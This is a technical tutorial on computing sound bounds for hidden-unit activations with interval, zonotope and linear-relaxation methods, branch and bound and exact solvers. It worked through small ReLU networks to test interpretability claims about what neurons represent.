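# Bounding Hidden-Layer Activations to Test Claims About What Neurons Represent

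## What a claim about a hidden unit says and what a bound can prove

Bounding the hidden activations of a neural network means computing a range that each activation must stay within for every input in a chosen set. The method comes from software verification, where engineers use it to prove that a program can never reach a bad state. It is also useful in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally. Researchers in this field nearly always support claims such as "this neuron responds only to pictures of dogs" with examples. Examples can disprove such a claim but cannot prove it, because the untested inputs vastly outnumber the tested ones. A bound covers every input in the set at once, so it can sometimes supply the proof. Often the bound is too wide to prove anything, and it is then hard to tell whether the claim is false or the bound is just loose.

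### Layers, units and features

A neural network converts one list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses, into another, such as a score for each category, through a series of layers. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and each number computed in them belongs to a hidden unit, or neuron. A unit first computes its pre-activation, which is a weighted sum of the values in the preceding layer plus a constant. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function to the pre-activation to get its activation. A very common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, h), which turns a negative pre-activation h into zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. A ReLU unit fires when its pre-activation is above zero and is silent otherwise. For other kinds of unit, one has to choose and state a threshold for firing.

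Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, use a network small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden layers of two ReLU units each:

z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)  z₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

z₃ = max(0, z₁ + 3z₂)  z₄ = max(0, −z₁ + 2z₂)

On the input (1, −1), the first layer gives 0 and 2, so z₃ and z₄ have pre-activations of 6 and 4 and both fire. On (1, 1), the first layer gives 2 and 0, so the pre-activations are 2 and −2 and only z₃ fires.

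Interpretability researchers want to know what a neuron's activations stand for. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues describe a neuron in a language model whose activation is large whenever the current word is "blue" and near zero otherwise. If changing that activation also pushes the model's output towards or away from blue things, they would conclude that the neuron corresponds to the concept of blue. Many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. This is one reason researchers now prefer to speak of features, which are structures in the space of activations that track a concept and affect the behaviour connected with it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, linear directions and parts of circuits among the meanings of "feature", and attributes the confusion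 to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Bounding a direction is almost the same as bounding a neuron, because reading off a direction means taking a weighted sum of activations, and a neuron's pre-activation is also such a sum.

A bound on the "blue" neuron alone can help establish when the neuron is large and when it is near zero, but not whether the rest of the network uses it, which is a causal question.

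### Four claims, written as statements about sets of inputs

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) treated a neuron's label as an exact claim that the neuron activates on all the strings the label covers and on no others. They tested 300 labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, chosen from those that GPT-4's own scoring rated highest. On average, a neuron activated on 64% of the test strings its label covered, and only 50% of the strings that activated it fell under the label. One neuron labeled "days of the week" did not activate on a mention of Thursday but did activate in a sentence about Philadelphia.

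"All" and "only" can fail separately, as they did here, so it pays to keep them apart. Write D for the set of all inputs under consideration, R for some part of D (an input region), h(x) for the unit's pre-activation on input x, and t for the threshold, which is zero for a ReLU. Four everyday claims then look like this:

| Claim | Statement | What proves it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit is silent on R | h(x) ≤ t for every x in R | An upper bound over R that is at or below t | One input in R with h(x) > t |
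| The unit fires throughout R | h(x) > t for every x in R | A lower bound over R that is above t | One input in R with h(x) ≤ t |
| The unit fires only on R | h(x) ≤ t for every x in D outside R | An upper bound over the rest of D that is at or below t | One input in D outside R with h(x) > t |
| The unit stays between a and b on R | a ≤ h(x) ≤ b for every x in R | A lower bound of at least a and an upper bound of at most b | One input in R with h(x) outside the range |

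The row for "only" is the one people get wrong. An "only" claim about a region R concerns the inputs outside R. For example, in the small box around the corner (1, −1) where x₁ is between 0.9 and 1 and x₂ is between −1 and −0.9, z₁ is at most 0.1 and z₂ is at least 1.8. The pre-activation of z₄ is therefore at least 3.5, which proves that z₄ fires throughout the box. This certificate is no evidence for or against the claim that z₄ fires only when x₂ is negative. That claim is false, because the pre-activation is 0.4 at (1, 0.2). A correct version is that z₄ fires only where x₂ is below 1/3, and proving it requires bounding z₄ over the whole strip from x₂ = 1/3 to 1.

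Verification tools were developed mainly for small neighbourhoods of inputs. The property their builders have studied most is robustness, which means that slight changes to a given input don't change the network's answer. A certificate for a small ball around one picture of a dog is well suited to testing robustness. Such certificates can't support the claim "this unit fires only on dogs", however many dog pictures they cover, because the claim is about inputs that aren't dogs and every ball contains only pictures of dogs.

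As R grows, "fires only on R" becomes easier to satisfy, and is trivially true when R is all of D, while "fires throughout R" becomes harder. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows how this affects ordinary testing, using an imaginary neuron that activates on pets. If one looks only at the images that activate it most, which is perhaps the most common test, "animal" scores as well as "pet", because every pet is an animal. If one checks only whether the neuron activates when the concept is present, "dog" scores as well as "pet". Proofs have the same problem. A proved "only" claim about a huge region may give very little information about the unit, and a unit that never fires satisfies every "only" claim.

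### The set of possible inputs comes first

The four statements have a definite meaning only once the input set D is fixed. Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) give the simplest reason in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*. They study ReLU units that are stably inactive, meaning they output zero on every valid input, or stably active, meaning their pre-activation is never negative on those inputs. If the inputs can be any real numbers, a first-layer unit with at least one nonzero weight is neither, because some inputs make its pre-activation positive and others make it negative. It can be stable only if the inputs are restricted. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, they take D to be every combination of 784 brightness values between 0 and 1.

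The full box is a simple choice of D, but it includes many unrealistic images. Albarghouthi (2021) notes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise. If a unit fires on sevens and on some patch of static, the claim "only on sevens" is false over the full box, although hardly anyone would mind. It would be better to restrict D to realistic images, but nobody has a formula for those, or for "contains a dog" (the later section on human concepts discusses this difficulty).

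The choice of D has already misled people working with text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes neurons in BERT, a language model, that appeared to encode a single simple concept on one dataset but showed a different pattern on another. If the first finding is read as an "only" claim, it could be true for one D and false for a larger one.

### Sound bounds, and why a failed proof refutes nothing

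A computer can cover infinitely many inputs by running the network once on a description of the whole set. *Verified SHAP* (2026) describes tools that do this. They start with a lower and an upper limit for each input variable and pass these limits through the network layer by layer, at each step computing an enclosure of everything the layer can produce. The enclosure may be a box, a zonotope or a pair of linear functions per unit, and the next section works through all of these on one unit. Most users want only the limits on the final output, but people studying hidden units want the intermediate ones. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) points out that verifiers in the widely used CROWN family produce provable bounds for every neuron along the way, and that one can extract them.

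The theory behind this is abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in Grenoble in the 1970s. *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2024) traces it to a 1973 summer school where Radhia Cousot heard Edsger Dijkstra prove programs correct by inventing invariants, statements that hold every time execution reaches a given point. She had the idea of calculating the invariants instead, starting with intervals. The paper usually cited as the foundation appeared in 1977. The Cousots differed from their predecessors partly because they proved their analysis correct against a formal definition of what a program does when it runs. According to Albarghouthi, interval methods reached neural-network verification only around 2018.

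The Cousots insisted on soundness, which for a network means that the computed set contains every value the unit takes on the region. The set normally contains other values too, because a simple shape seldom fits the true values exactly. If the whole set lies at or below the threshold, so do the true values, and the unit is silent. If part of the set lies above the threshold, the calculation cannot show whether the unit actually takes any of the values in that part.

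Kwiatkowska and Zhang list three possible results of a verification attempt: proved, refuted by a concrete input, or inconclusive. A method that can end inconclusively is called incomplete. Complete methods encode the network exactly, but the problem is NP-hard and their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. In 2021 Albarghouthi estimated that they could handle networks with around a hundred thousand ReLUs, which was small even then. He also notes that most of these methods reason about exact real numbers. Because computers round, a property proved for the idealised network can fail when the network is actually run.

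### The bracket around the true maximum

Suppose the claim is that a unit's pre-activation stays at or below t on R, and the sound upper bound, U, comes out above t. To find out what went wrong one needs information from the other side. Let M be the true maximum over R, which is usually unknown. A counterexample search tries inputs from R, at random or by following the gradient uphill, and keeps the largest value it meets, L. An actual input produced that value, so M cannot be smaller. Together the two calculations give

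L ≤ M ≤ U.

If U is at or below t, the claim is true. If L is above t, the claim is false, and the input that gave L is the counterexample. In the remaining case, L ≤ t < U, the threshold lies inside the bracket and neither calculation decides the matter. A bound in that position is vacuous: it is perfectly sound, and too wide to prove the claim it was computed for even if the claim is true. (For lower bounds everything turns upside down, with a search for the smallest value.)

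The unit z₃, with both inputs ranging from −1 to 1, shows all three cases. Kwiatkowska and Zhang use linear functions to obtain an upper bound of 7 on its pre-activation. The pre-activation is 6 at the corner (1, −1), so the true maximum lies between 6 and 7. The bound proves the claim "never above 8", the value at the corner refutes "never above 5", and the bound is vacuous for "never above 6.5". It therefore makes little sense to call a bound vacuous without naming the claim.

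In a network this small, one can settle the last case by hand. If z₁ and z₂ are both on, the pre-activation equals 4x₁ − 2x₂, which is at most 6. If only z₂ is on, it equals 3(x₁ − x₂), which is also at most 6. In the other two cases it is at most 2. The true maximum is therefore 6, so the claim about 6.5 is true, but the bound was too loose to prove it. The bounds on z₄ are exact, because the corners (1, 1) and (1, −1) reach both ends of the computed range, −2 to 4.

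In larger networks, nobody can check every case this way, and a wide bracket is harder to interpret because the bound may be loose or the search may have been poor. Huang and colleagues calculate how poor a search can be for a neuron that fires on "2000" but never on "2001" and is labeled "2000 and 2001". If n% of texts contain "2001", five random texts will expose the mistake with a probability of only about 5n%, which is close to zero for a rare string. A low L after a cursory search is therefore weak evidence that the claim is true. After a thorough search, it is stronger evidence, though still not proof, and it becomes reasonable to work on tightening the bound next.

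Serra and colleagues search for stable units with an algorithm that exploits the fact that refuting stability takes less computation than proving it. They first run the training set through the network and cross off every unit seen both on and off. An exact solver then searches for inputs that put the remaining units into states not yet observed. When it proves that no such input exists, every unit still on the list is stable over the whole of D, including inputs that are noise. On MNIST classifiers, trained with a penalty on large weights that did not hurt accuracy, they could remove about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections without changing the output for any valid input. Their largest networks had five hidden layers of 100 units or two of 800, and an exact solver could still finish within minutes at that size.

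## One hidden unit bounded by intervals, zonotopes and linear functions

The hand-sized network from the previous section needs only a small change to show how the main bounding methods work and where they go wrong. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between −1 and 1. The first layer takes their sum and their difference and applies a ReLU to each:

s = x₁ + x₂  d = x₁ − x₂

h₁ = max(0, s)  h₂ = max(0, d)

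The unit under test, u, sits in the second layer. Its pre-activation is

p = h₁ + h₂ − 1

Apart from the −1, u is a neuron that Singh, Gehr and colleagues used to explain their method DeepPoly in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019).

The claim is that u fires only when x₁ is positive. Proving it takes an upper bound on p over the remaining inputs, where x₁ is between −1 and 0. This bound is easy to find by hand. Since s and d add up to 2x₁, they cannot both be positive when x₁ is zero or negative. At most one of h₁ and h₂ is then above zero, and neither can exceed 1, so p is at most 0. The claim is therefore true, but p reaches 0 at the points (0, 1) and (0, −1), so a method that gives an upper bound even slightly above 0 will fail to prove it.

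A second claim, that u fires throughout the strip where x₁ runs from 0.6 to 1, requires a lower bound on p. A ReLU's output is never less than its input, so h₁ + h₂ is at least s + d. Therefore p is at least 2x₁ − 1, which is at least 0.2 on this strip.

Both hand proofs depend on x₂ cancelling in s + d. The methods below differ mainly in how much of that cancellation they preserve through the ReLUs.

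### Intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps one lower and one upper limit per neuron. To get the upper limit of a weighted sum, take the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative weight. For the lower limit, do the opposite. *Verified SHAP* writes the rule for a whole layer by separating the weight matrix W into its positive part W⁺ and its negative part W⁻:

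lower limits out = W⁺ · (lower limits in) + W⁻ · (upper limits in) + constants

upper limits out = W⁺ · (upper limits in) + W⁻ · (lower limits in) + constants

The ReLU rule is simpler still. If the pre-activation lies between l and r, the activation lies between max(0, l) and max(0, r).

For x₁ between −1 and 0, both s and d range from −2 to 1. Each of h₁ and h₂ then ranges from 0 to 1, and p from −1 to 1. The upper limit on p is 1, but its true maximum is 0, so the proof fails.

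Every range in the first layer is exact. The error arises when IBP adds the upper limits of h₁ and h₂. The unit h₁ reaches 1 only when x₂ is 1, and h₂ reaches 1 only when x₂ is −1, but a box cannot record this, so the sum in effect uses two different values of x₂ at once. On the strip from 0.6 to 1, the lower limit is too low for the same reason. Both s and d range from −0.4 to 2, so h₁ and h₂ range from 0 to 2, and the lower limit on p is −1, while its true minimum is 0.2.

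IBP takes only a small multiple of the compute of an ordinary run of the network, but its boxes widen from layer to layer. Despite this looseness, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that objectives built on IBP consistently outperform those built on tighter relaxations for training networks to be easy to certify. One proposed explanation is that tighter relaxations make the training objective less smooth and harder to optimise.

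### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps track of where each neuron's uncertainty comes from. It writes every neuron as a centre plus weighted noise terms, where each noise term ε can take any value from −1 to 1 and several neurons can share it. For x₁ between −1 and 0, the inputs become

x₁ = −1/2 + ε₁/2  x₂ = ε₂

A weighted sum acts on the centres and on the weights of the noise terms separately, and it is exact. So

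s = −1/2 + ε₁/2 + ε₂  d = −1/2 + ε₁/2 − ε₂

The range of each expression is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its noise weights. This again gives −2 to 1 for both s and d. But adding the two expressions cancels ε₂, so s + d ranges from −2 to 0, which is correct. Adding the intervals would give −4 to 2.

The ReLU is where a zonotope loses precision. In 2018, Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, introduced the rule used in their verifier DeepZ. If the pre-activation z is never negative, its expression passes through unchanged, and if z is never positive, the result is zero. For an unstable neuron, whose range runs from a negative l to a positive r, the rule is

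ReLU(z) = λz + μ + μ·ε_new, with λ = r / (r − l) and μ = −r·l / (2(r − l))

On a graph of the ReLU, this encloses the bent line in a parallelogram whose long sides have slope λ. Singh and colleagues prove that this slope minimizes the parallelogram's area. The new noise term represents the unknown height within the parallelogram.

With l = −2 and r = 1, both λ and μ are 1/3, and the rest is arithmetic:

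h₁ = 1/6 + ε₁/6 + ε₂/3 + ε₃/3

h₂ = 1/6 + ε₁/6 − ε₂/3 + ε₄/3

p = −2/3 + ε₁/3 + ε₃/3 + ε₄/3

The range of p is −5/3 to 1/3. The upper limit has fallen from 1 to 1/3 because ε₂ cancelled. It is still above zero because the zonotope treats ε₃ and ε₄ as independent, which allows both ReLUs to be at the top of their parallelograms for the same input.

The lower limit, however, is worse than the −1 that intervals gave. Each parallelogram extends below zero, so the zonotope's range for h₁ is −2/3 to 1, although a ReLU can never output a negative number. Computing both kinds of range and keeping the better limit on each side is therefore worthwhile, and the result is sound because both ranges are.

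On the strip from 0.6 to 1, x₁ is 0.8 + 0.2ε₁, the range of s and d is −0.4 to 2, λ is 5/6 and μ is 1/6. This gives

p = 2/3 + ε₁/3 + ε₃/6 + ε₄/6

which ranges from 0 to 4/3. Firing requires p to be above zero, so the zonotope reaches the threshold exactly and just fails.

One ReLU step takes time proportional to the number of noise terms. Every unstable neuron adds a term, so a large input region is slower to analyse as well as harder to prove anything about. The method still scales quite well. DeepZ took 133 seconds on average to analyse an image region in a network of 88,500 hidden units, which its developers had trained to be certifiable.

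### Linear functions carried back to the input

DeepPoly and CROWN arrived at nearly the same method from different directions. They give every neuron a lower and an upper linear function of the neurons before it. For a weighted sum, both functions are just the sum itself. For an unstable ReLU with pre-activation z between l and r, they are

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ r(z − l) / (r − l)

The upper function is the chord that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower function is a line through the origin with slope α, and any α from 0 to 1 is sound. DeepPoly sets α to 0 when r is at most −l and to 1 otherwise, because that choice leaves the smaller area between the lines.

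To bound a unit, one starts from its weighted sum and substitutes these functions backwards, layer by layer, until only inputs remain. Signs matter here. For an upper bound on the unit, a neuron with a positive coefficient gets its upper function and a neuron with a negative coefficient its lower one. For x₁ between −1 and 0, the chords are

h₁ ≤ (s + 2)/3  h₂ ≤ (d + 2)/3

Adding them and subtracting 1 gives

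p ≤ (s + d + 4)/3 − 1 = (2x₁ + 1)/3

The linear function's largest value is 1/3, at x₁ = 0. The zonotope gave the same number because the top of its parallelogram lies along the chord. The linear function is also at or below zero wherever x₁ is at most −1/2, so this one calculation proves that u is inactive on half the region.

The backward substitution is essential. If one instead inserts the upper limits of h₁ and h₂ directly, the answer is 1, as with intervals. Singh and colleagues make the same comparison in the DeepPoly paper for h₁ + h₂ over the full square of inputs, where substitution gives an upper limit of 3 and direct insertion gives 4. (The true maximum is 2.)

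On the strip from 0.6 to 1, r is 2 and −l is only 0.4, so DeepPoly sets α to 1. The lower functions are then s and d themselves, and

p ≥ s + d − 1 = 2x₁ − 1 ≥ 0.2

This mechanically reproduces the hand proof that u fires throughout the strip. The zonotope could not prove this because the lower line of its parallelogram must have the same slope as its chord, here 5/6. That gives a lower bound of 5/6 × 1.2 − 1, which is exactly 0 rather than positive.

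| Input region | True range of p | Intervals | Zonotope | Linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ from −1 to 0 | −1 to 0 | −1 to 1 | −5/3 to 1/3 | −1 to 1/3 |
| x₁ from 0.6 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 | −1 to 3 | 0 to 4/3 | 0.2 to 4/3 |
| x₁ from −1 to 0, x₂ from 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | −1 to 0 | −3/2 to 0 | −1 to 0 |

(The last row anticipates the splitting described below.)

DeepPoly keeps only one of the lower lines 0 and z for each unstable neuron. Both are sound, and together with the chord they form a triangle that fits the ReLU more closely, but keeping both would produce too many lower functions. The output p would have four: −1, s − 1, d − 1 and s + d − 1. A sum over twenty unstable neurons with positive weights would have about a million. With one line per neuron, bounding a single neuron takes time proportional to the number of layers times the square of the widest layer's size, and different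 neurons in the same layer can be bounded in parallel.

The approach also works for smooth nonlinearities. For S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid, DeepZ uses two parallel lines whose slope is the smaller of the function's slopes at l and r. DeepPoly chooses its upper and lower lines separately. It uses the chord between the curve's endpoints as the upper line if the curve is convex over the interval, and as the lower line if the curve is concave.

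### Inner ranges first, and how to stop at an inner layer

Every ReLU rule needs l and r, so a verifier has to bound the neurons in one layer before it can relax them and move on to the next. Loose ranges loosen every bound built on them. If we used the range of s and d over the full square of inputs, −2 to 2, instead of −2 to 1, the chords would become (s + 2)/2 and (d + 2)/2. The bound on p would then be x₁ + 1, with a maximum of 1 instead of 1/3, which is no better than the interval bound.

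*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes the usual order of work. The tool first runs IBP through the whole network to find unstable neurons. It then runs a separate backward pass from each inner layer whose ranges it needs to tighten, and a final pass from the output. It skips an inner pass when IBP is already exact, as it is for s and d, which depend directly on the inputs. CROWN-IBP, a variant that needs less computation, omits all the inner passes and gives looser results.

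Bounding a third-layer unit that takes u as an input would likewise require a range for p, and the range −1 to 1/3 makes u look unstable on a region where it never fires. This is one way bounds get looser with depth, which the next section covers.

One can also bound a particular hidden unit directly, rather than reading off its range as a by-product. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) computes a hidden neuron's range by treating the neuron as the network's output. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) formulates this as minimising the neuron's pre-activation to get the lower limit, and minimising the negative of the pre-activation to get the upper limit. In practice, one can delete everything after that unit and give a verifier the rest as if it were the complete network. LeCates and Wu's tool bounds each output separately when it receives a network without an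 output property, so a truncated network would yield a range for every unit in its last remaining layer.

According to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), the verifier α,β-CROWN tries to prove that a function F is strictly above zero on a box. To test whether u is silent, the property should be that −p is at least zero. The strict property −p > 0 is false even though u is silent, because p equals zero at (0, 1). If the tool accepts only strict properties, the property should be that p is below some small threshold such as 0.001.

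To test a claim that compares two units, one should bound their difference as a single quantity instead of comparing their separate ranges. In Singh and colleagues' DeepPoly example, two outputs have ranges of 1 to 5.5 and 0 to 2, which overlap and so cannot show which output is larger. Substituting back to the inputs bounds the first output minus the second between 1 and 4, which proves that the first is always larger.

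### Better slopes

DeepPoly uses a rule of thumb to choose between 0 and 1 for the lower slope. Every α between 0 and 1 is sound, so α-CROWN searches for a better value by gradient ascent, and the bound is valid whenever the search stops. On the strip from 0.6 to 1, if both ReLUs use the same slope, the lower limit on p is 1.2α − 1, which rises from −1 at α = 0, through 0 at α = 5/6, to 0.2 at α = 1. DeepPoly had already chosen α = 1, the best slope in this case. In a larger network, the best slope for a neuron depends on which unit is being bounded and whether the limit is lower or upper, so LeCates and Wu optimise separate sets of slopes for lower and upper limits.

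Optimising slopes does not tighten the upper bound on p for the silence claim. Only the lower lines have an adjustable slope, α, and because p has positive weights on h₁ and h₂, its upper bound uses only the chords. Tighter ranges for s and d would lower the chords, but those ranges are already exact. If h₁ had a negative weight, the upper bound would use its lower line and depend on α.

Linear programming is a stronger tool, but it doesn't help here either. A solver keeps the full triangle around each ReLU and finds the highest p that all the triangles allow. At x₁ = x₂ = 0, the triangles allow h₁ and h₂ both to be 2/3, although the network gives 0 for both, so the solver again returns 1/3. No method that relaxes these two ReLUs one at a time can do better on this region. Methods such as kPoly and PRIMA relax several ReLUs jointly, and Wang and colleagues count them among the strongest that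 work without splitting.

In deeper networks, α-CROWN can give tighter bounds than the linear programming solver. Xu and colleagues explain that the solver must hold the inner ranges fixed, because letting them vary would make the problem nonlinear. Gradient ascent doesn't have to hold them fixed, so when it adjusts slopes in early layers, it also tightens the ranges that later relaxations depend on.

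### Splitting the region

We can split the remaining problem at x₂ = 0. When x₂ is between 0 and 1, d = x₁ − x₂ ranges from −2 to 0, so h₂ is off and p = h₁ − 1. Since h₁ is at most 1, p is at most 0. In the other half, h₁ is off, and the same argument applies to h₂. The two halves cover every input with x₁ between −1 and 0, which proves the claim using only interval bounds.

The cut at x₂ = 0 works because it removes an unstable neuron from each half. If a verifier cut along x₁ instead, the linear functions would quickly settle the claim on the slices further from zero, but one slice would always touch x₁ = 0. With width w, that slice has an upper bound of w/(2 + w). Halving repeatedly from the full region gives bounds of 1/3, 1/5, 1/9, 1/17 and so on. They keep shrinking but never reach zero, because the claim has no slack.

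Branch and bound automates this. A verifier computes bounds over the region, splits it if the result is inconclusive, and repeats this on the parts until it has proved the claim for all of them, found a counterexample or run out of time. Splitting the inputs is practical when there are few of them. The α,β-CROWN tutorial describes verifiers for control systems that process tens of thousands of small boxes at once on a graphics processor. But Xu and colleagues point out that the computation needed for input splitting grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and an MNIST image has 784 inputs.

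For images, most verifiers split on neurons. They pick an unstable ReLU and treat its on and off cases separately, so that in each case it becomes linear and needs no relaxation. Try this with h₁. In the off case, p = h₂ − 1, which is at most 0. In the on case, h₁ = s, and with the chord for h₂ the bound is

p ≤ s + (d + 2)/3 − 1 = (4x₁ + 2x₂ − 1)/3

This has a maximum of 1/3, at (0, 1), so splitting does not improve the bound in the on case. The calculation used s ≥ 0 to make h₁ linear but did not restrict the maximum to points where s ≥ 0.

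Wang and colleagues' β-CROWN puts the forgotten condition back. Because s is at least 0 in this case, adding a non-negative multiple of s to d can only raise it:

d ≤ d + βs for any β ≥ 0

With β = 0 the upper limit on d is still 1. With β = 1 the right-hand side becomes 2x₁, which is at most 0. So h₂ is off, p = s − 1, and p is at most 0. The proof is complete. As with α, every allowed value of β gives a sound bound, and the program can search for a good one by gradient ascent. (Their published formula for inner ranges uses only conditions from earlier layers, and s and d are in the same layer. A verifier following it to the letter would split h₂ as well and finish one step later.)

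Ignoring a case's conditions does more harm when no input satisfies them. No input with x₁ between −1 and −0.1 turns on both h₁ and h₂. A verifier that splits on both neurons may still examine that combination, where p would equal 2x₁ − 1, and report a lower limit of −3. The real p never falls below −1, but with no ReLU left to split, the verifier cannot improve this limit by splitting further. Xu and colleagues prove that branch and bound with plain linear bounds is therefore incomplete, even after it has split every neuron. They called a linear programming solver on the difficult cases because it can detect contradictory conditions. In β-CROWN, contradictory conditions let the lower limit rise without end as the multipliers grow. Here, using the same β for both conditions gives a limit of −1 + 0.2(β − 1) once β is above 1. No real p could satisfy all of these limits, so the verifier can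 discard the case.

Wang and colleagues measured the benefit of this on robustness properties of classifiers for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. On one of their three networks, a verifier that solved a linear program for every case examined about 1,000 cases per property. It took 2,368 seconds on average and reached its one-hour limit on 36% of properties. Their own verifier examined about 208,000 cases in 118 seconds and timed out on 3%. It can search far more cases because each bound takes so little computation.

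Splitting can make up for very loose bounds. On an MNIST network labelled 5×100, DeepPoly's linear functions alone certified 16% of images and β-CROWN with splitting certified 69.9%, while attacks showed that no method could certify more than 84.2%. β-CROWN took an average of 102 seconds per image, compared with 0.7 for DeepPoly. For the small fully connected networks in this comparison, Wang and colleagues spent up to 80% of the allotted time computing some of the inner ranges with an exact solver before splitting, because tighter inner ranges helped so much. This is encouraging for anyone mainly interested in the inner ranges.

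### Exact solvers

An exact solver returns the true maximum instead of a bracket around it. One common approach, mixed-integer linear programming, gives each unstable ReLU a variable that must be 0 or 1, for off or on. Another is satisfiability modulo theories, which combines logical search over the on and off cases with arithmetic. For u on the region where x₁ is at most 0, there are only four combinations to consider:

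- both on: p = 2x₁ − 1, at most −1
- only h₁ on: p = x₁ + x₂ − 1, at most 0
- only h₂ on: p = x₁ − x₂ − 1, at most 0
- both off: p = −1

The maximum is 0, which settles the claim. With n unstable neurons, there can be up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off states, so exact methods can take exponential time. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, β-CROWN finished most properties in minutes, while a mixed-integer solver adapted to neural networks timed out on 68% of the same set.

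Branch and bound on neurons is also exact if it runs to completion and accounts for the conditions its splits impose. If it stops early, the worst bound among the cases still open is a sound bound for the whole region.

### Current tools and the problem of rounding

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines most of these techniques. It first tries optimised slopes and starts branch and bound only if the result is inconclusive, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). LeCates and Wu report that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT took the top two places in the last two editions of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. Both use the Python library auto_LiRPA to compute their bounds. Other tools in current use include Marabou, ERAN, NNV, nnenum, PyRAT, VeriNet and CORA.

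LeCates and Wu's own tool, Luna, is a C++ alternative to auto_LiRPA. On 11 sets of benchmarks from the 2025 competition, run without a graphics processor, Luna's average ranges were narrower than auto_LiRPA's on five, equal on four and slightly wider on two, and it was faster on all 11. Luna handles fully connected and convolutional layers with ReLUs, but its list of supported operations doesn't include the softmax in attention layers. Verifying attention requires additional methods, such as the polynomial zonotopes in the later section on BERT-tiny and GPT-2.

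The calculations for u all assume exact arithmetic. DeepZ and DeepPoly allow for rounding errors by moving every lower limit down and every upper limit up, and by storing each coefficient as a tiny interval, which guarantees their bounds for floating-point arithmetic. Most of the fastest tools don't do this. LeCates and Wu state that Luna, like other leading verifiers, computes its bounds in ordinary floating-point numbers, so its guarantees hold only up to rounding error.

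Rounding error is usually far too small to matter, but it can matter when a limit equals the threshold exactly. The claim that u fires throughout the strip from x₁ = 0.5 to 1 is false, because p is exactly 0 at (0.5, 0). The linear lower limit on that strip is also exactly 0, so an upward error in the last digit would make it slightly positive and appear to prove the claim. Outward rounding prevents that, but it can also push a correct upper limit of 0 slightly above zero and lose the proof that u is silent when x₁ is at most 0. With a tool that rounds in the ordinary way, it is sensible to accept a proof only if the limit clears the threshold by much more than the possible rounding error. The lower limit of 0.2 on the strip from 0.6 to 1 easily does. The claim that u is silent has no margin, so one would have to weaken it slightly, for example to "p never exceeds 0.001 when x₁ is at most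 0".

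## Why bounds widen at inner layers

When x₁ runs from −1 to 0, the unit u from the previous section never fires, but the linear functions give an upper bound of 1/3 on its pre-activation p. Gaps like this one widen at deeper layers. Calculating bounds for a unit that takes u as an input starts from too wide a range for u and adds further error, and in a real network the unit may have hundreds of such inputs.

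### Sources of looseness

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) identifies three reasons why methods that relax a network layer by layer give loose bounds: they use a box, they recurse from layer to layer, and they relax each unstable neuron. All three apply as soon as u feeds into another unit.

A verifier relaxes a layer's ReLUs over a box, with a separate range for each pre-activation. For u, this box allows s and d to both be 1, although s + d equals 2x₁ and is never above 0. DeepPoly uses that equation when it substitutes back to the inputs, but by then it has already drawn the chord over each ReLU from that ReLU's own range. If a verifier instead enclosed both ReLUs together, in the convex hull of all reachable combinations of s, d, h₁ and h₂, the upper bound on p would fall to exactly 0, because p is a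 weighted sum of h₁ and h₂ plus a constant, and taking the hull does not change the maximum of such a sum. The whole gap of 1/3 therefore comes from ignoring how s and d vary together when relaxing the ReLUs.

The recursion passes this gap on. The computed range for p is −1 to 1/3, so u counts as unstable, and the chord gives its activation an upper limit of (p + 1)/4.

Relaxing an unstable neuron costs further precision. Substituting the earlier result, p ≤ (2x₁ + 1)/3, into the chord gives

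activation of u ≤ (x₁ + 2)/6

which is positive on the whole region. At x₁ = −1, the linear bound on p was −1/3, low enough to prove that u is silent there. The chord turns this into an upper limit of 1/6 on an activation that is really 0. A third-layer unit that adds up ten units like u would get an upper limit of 10/3 on a sum that is always 0. Such errors can't cancel, because a sound upper limit only ever errs upwards.

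### How fast intervals grow

IBP is the easiest method to analyse. Write each range as a centre plus or minus a radius r. Subtracting the rule for lower limits from the rule for upper limits shows what a weighted sum does to the radii:

r′ = |W| · r

Here |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The signs have disappeared, so the radii always add up.

Suppose that a layer has n inputs, all with radius r, and that its weights are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. This is a common way to initialise ReLU networks before training. The average absolute value of such a weight is √(2/n) · √(2/π), or 2/√(πn), and adding up n of them gives

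r′ ≈ 2√(n/π) · r

For n = 100 units, the radius grows by a factor of about 11. A ReLU then turns a range of −r to r into 0 to r, which halves the radius. The average effect is the same when the ranges are narrow compared with the pre-activations, because about half the neurons are off and pass on no uncertainty, while the rest pass on all of it. The net factor per layer is therefore √(n/π), or about 5.6 for 100 units and about 18 for 1,000.

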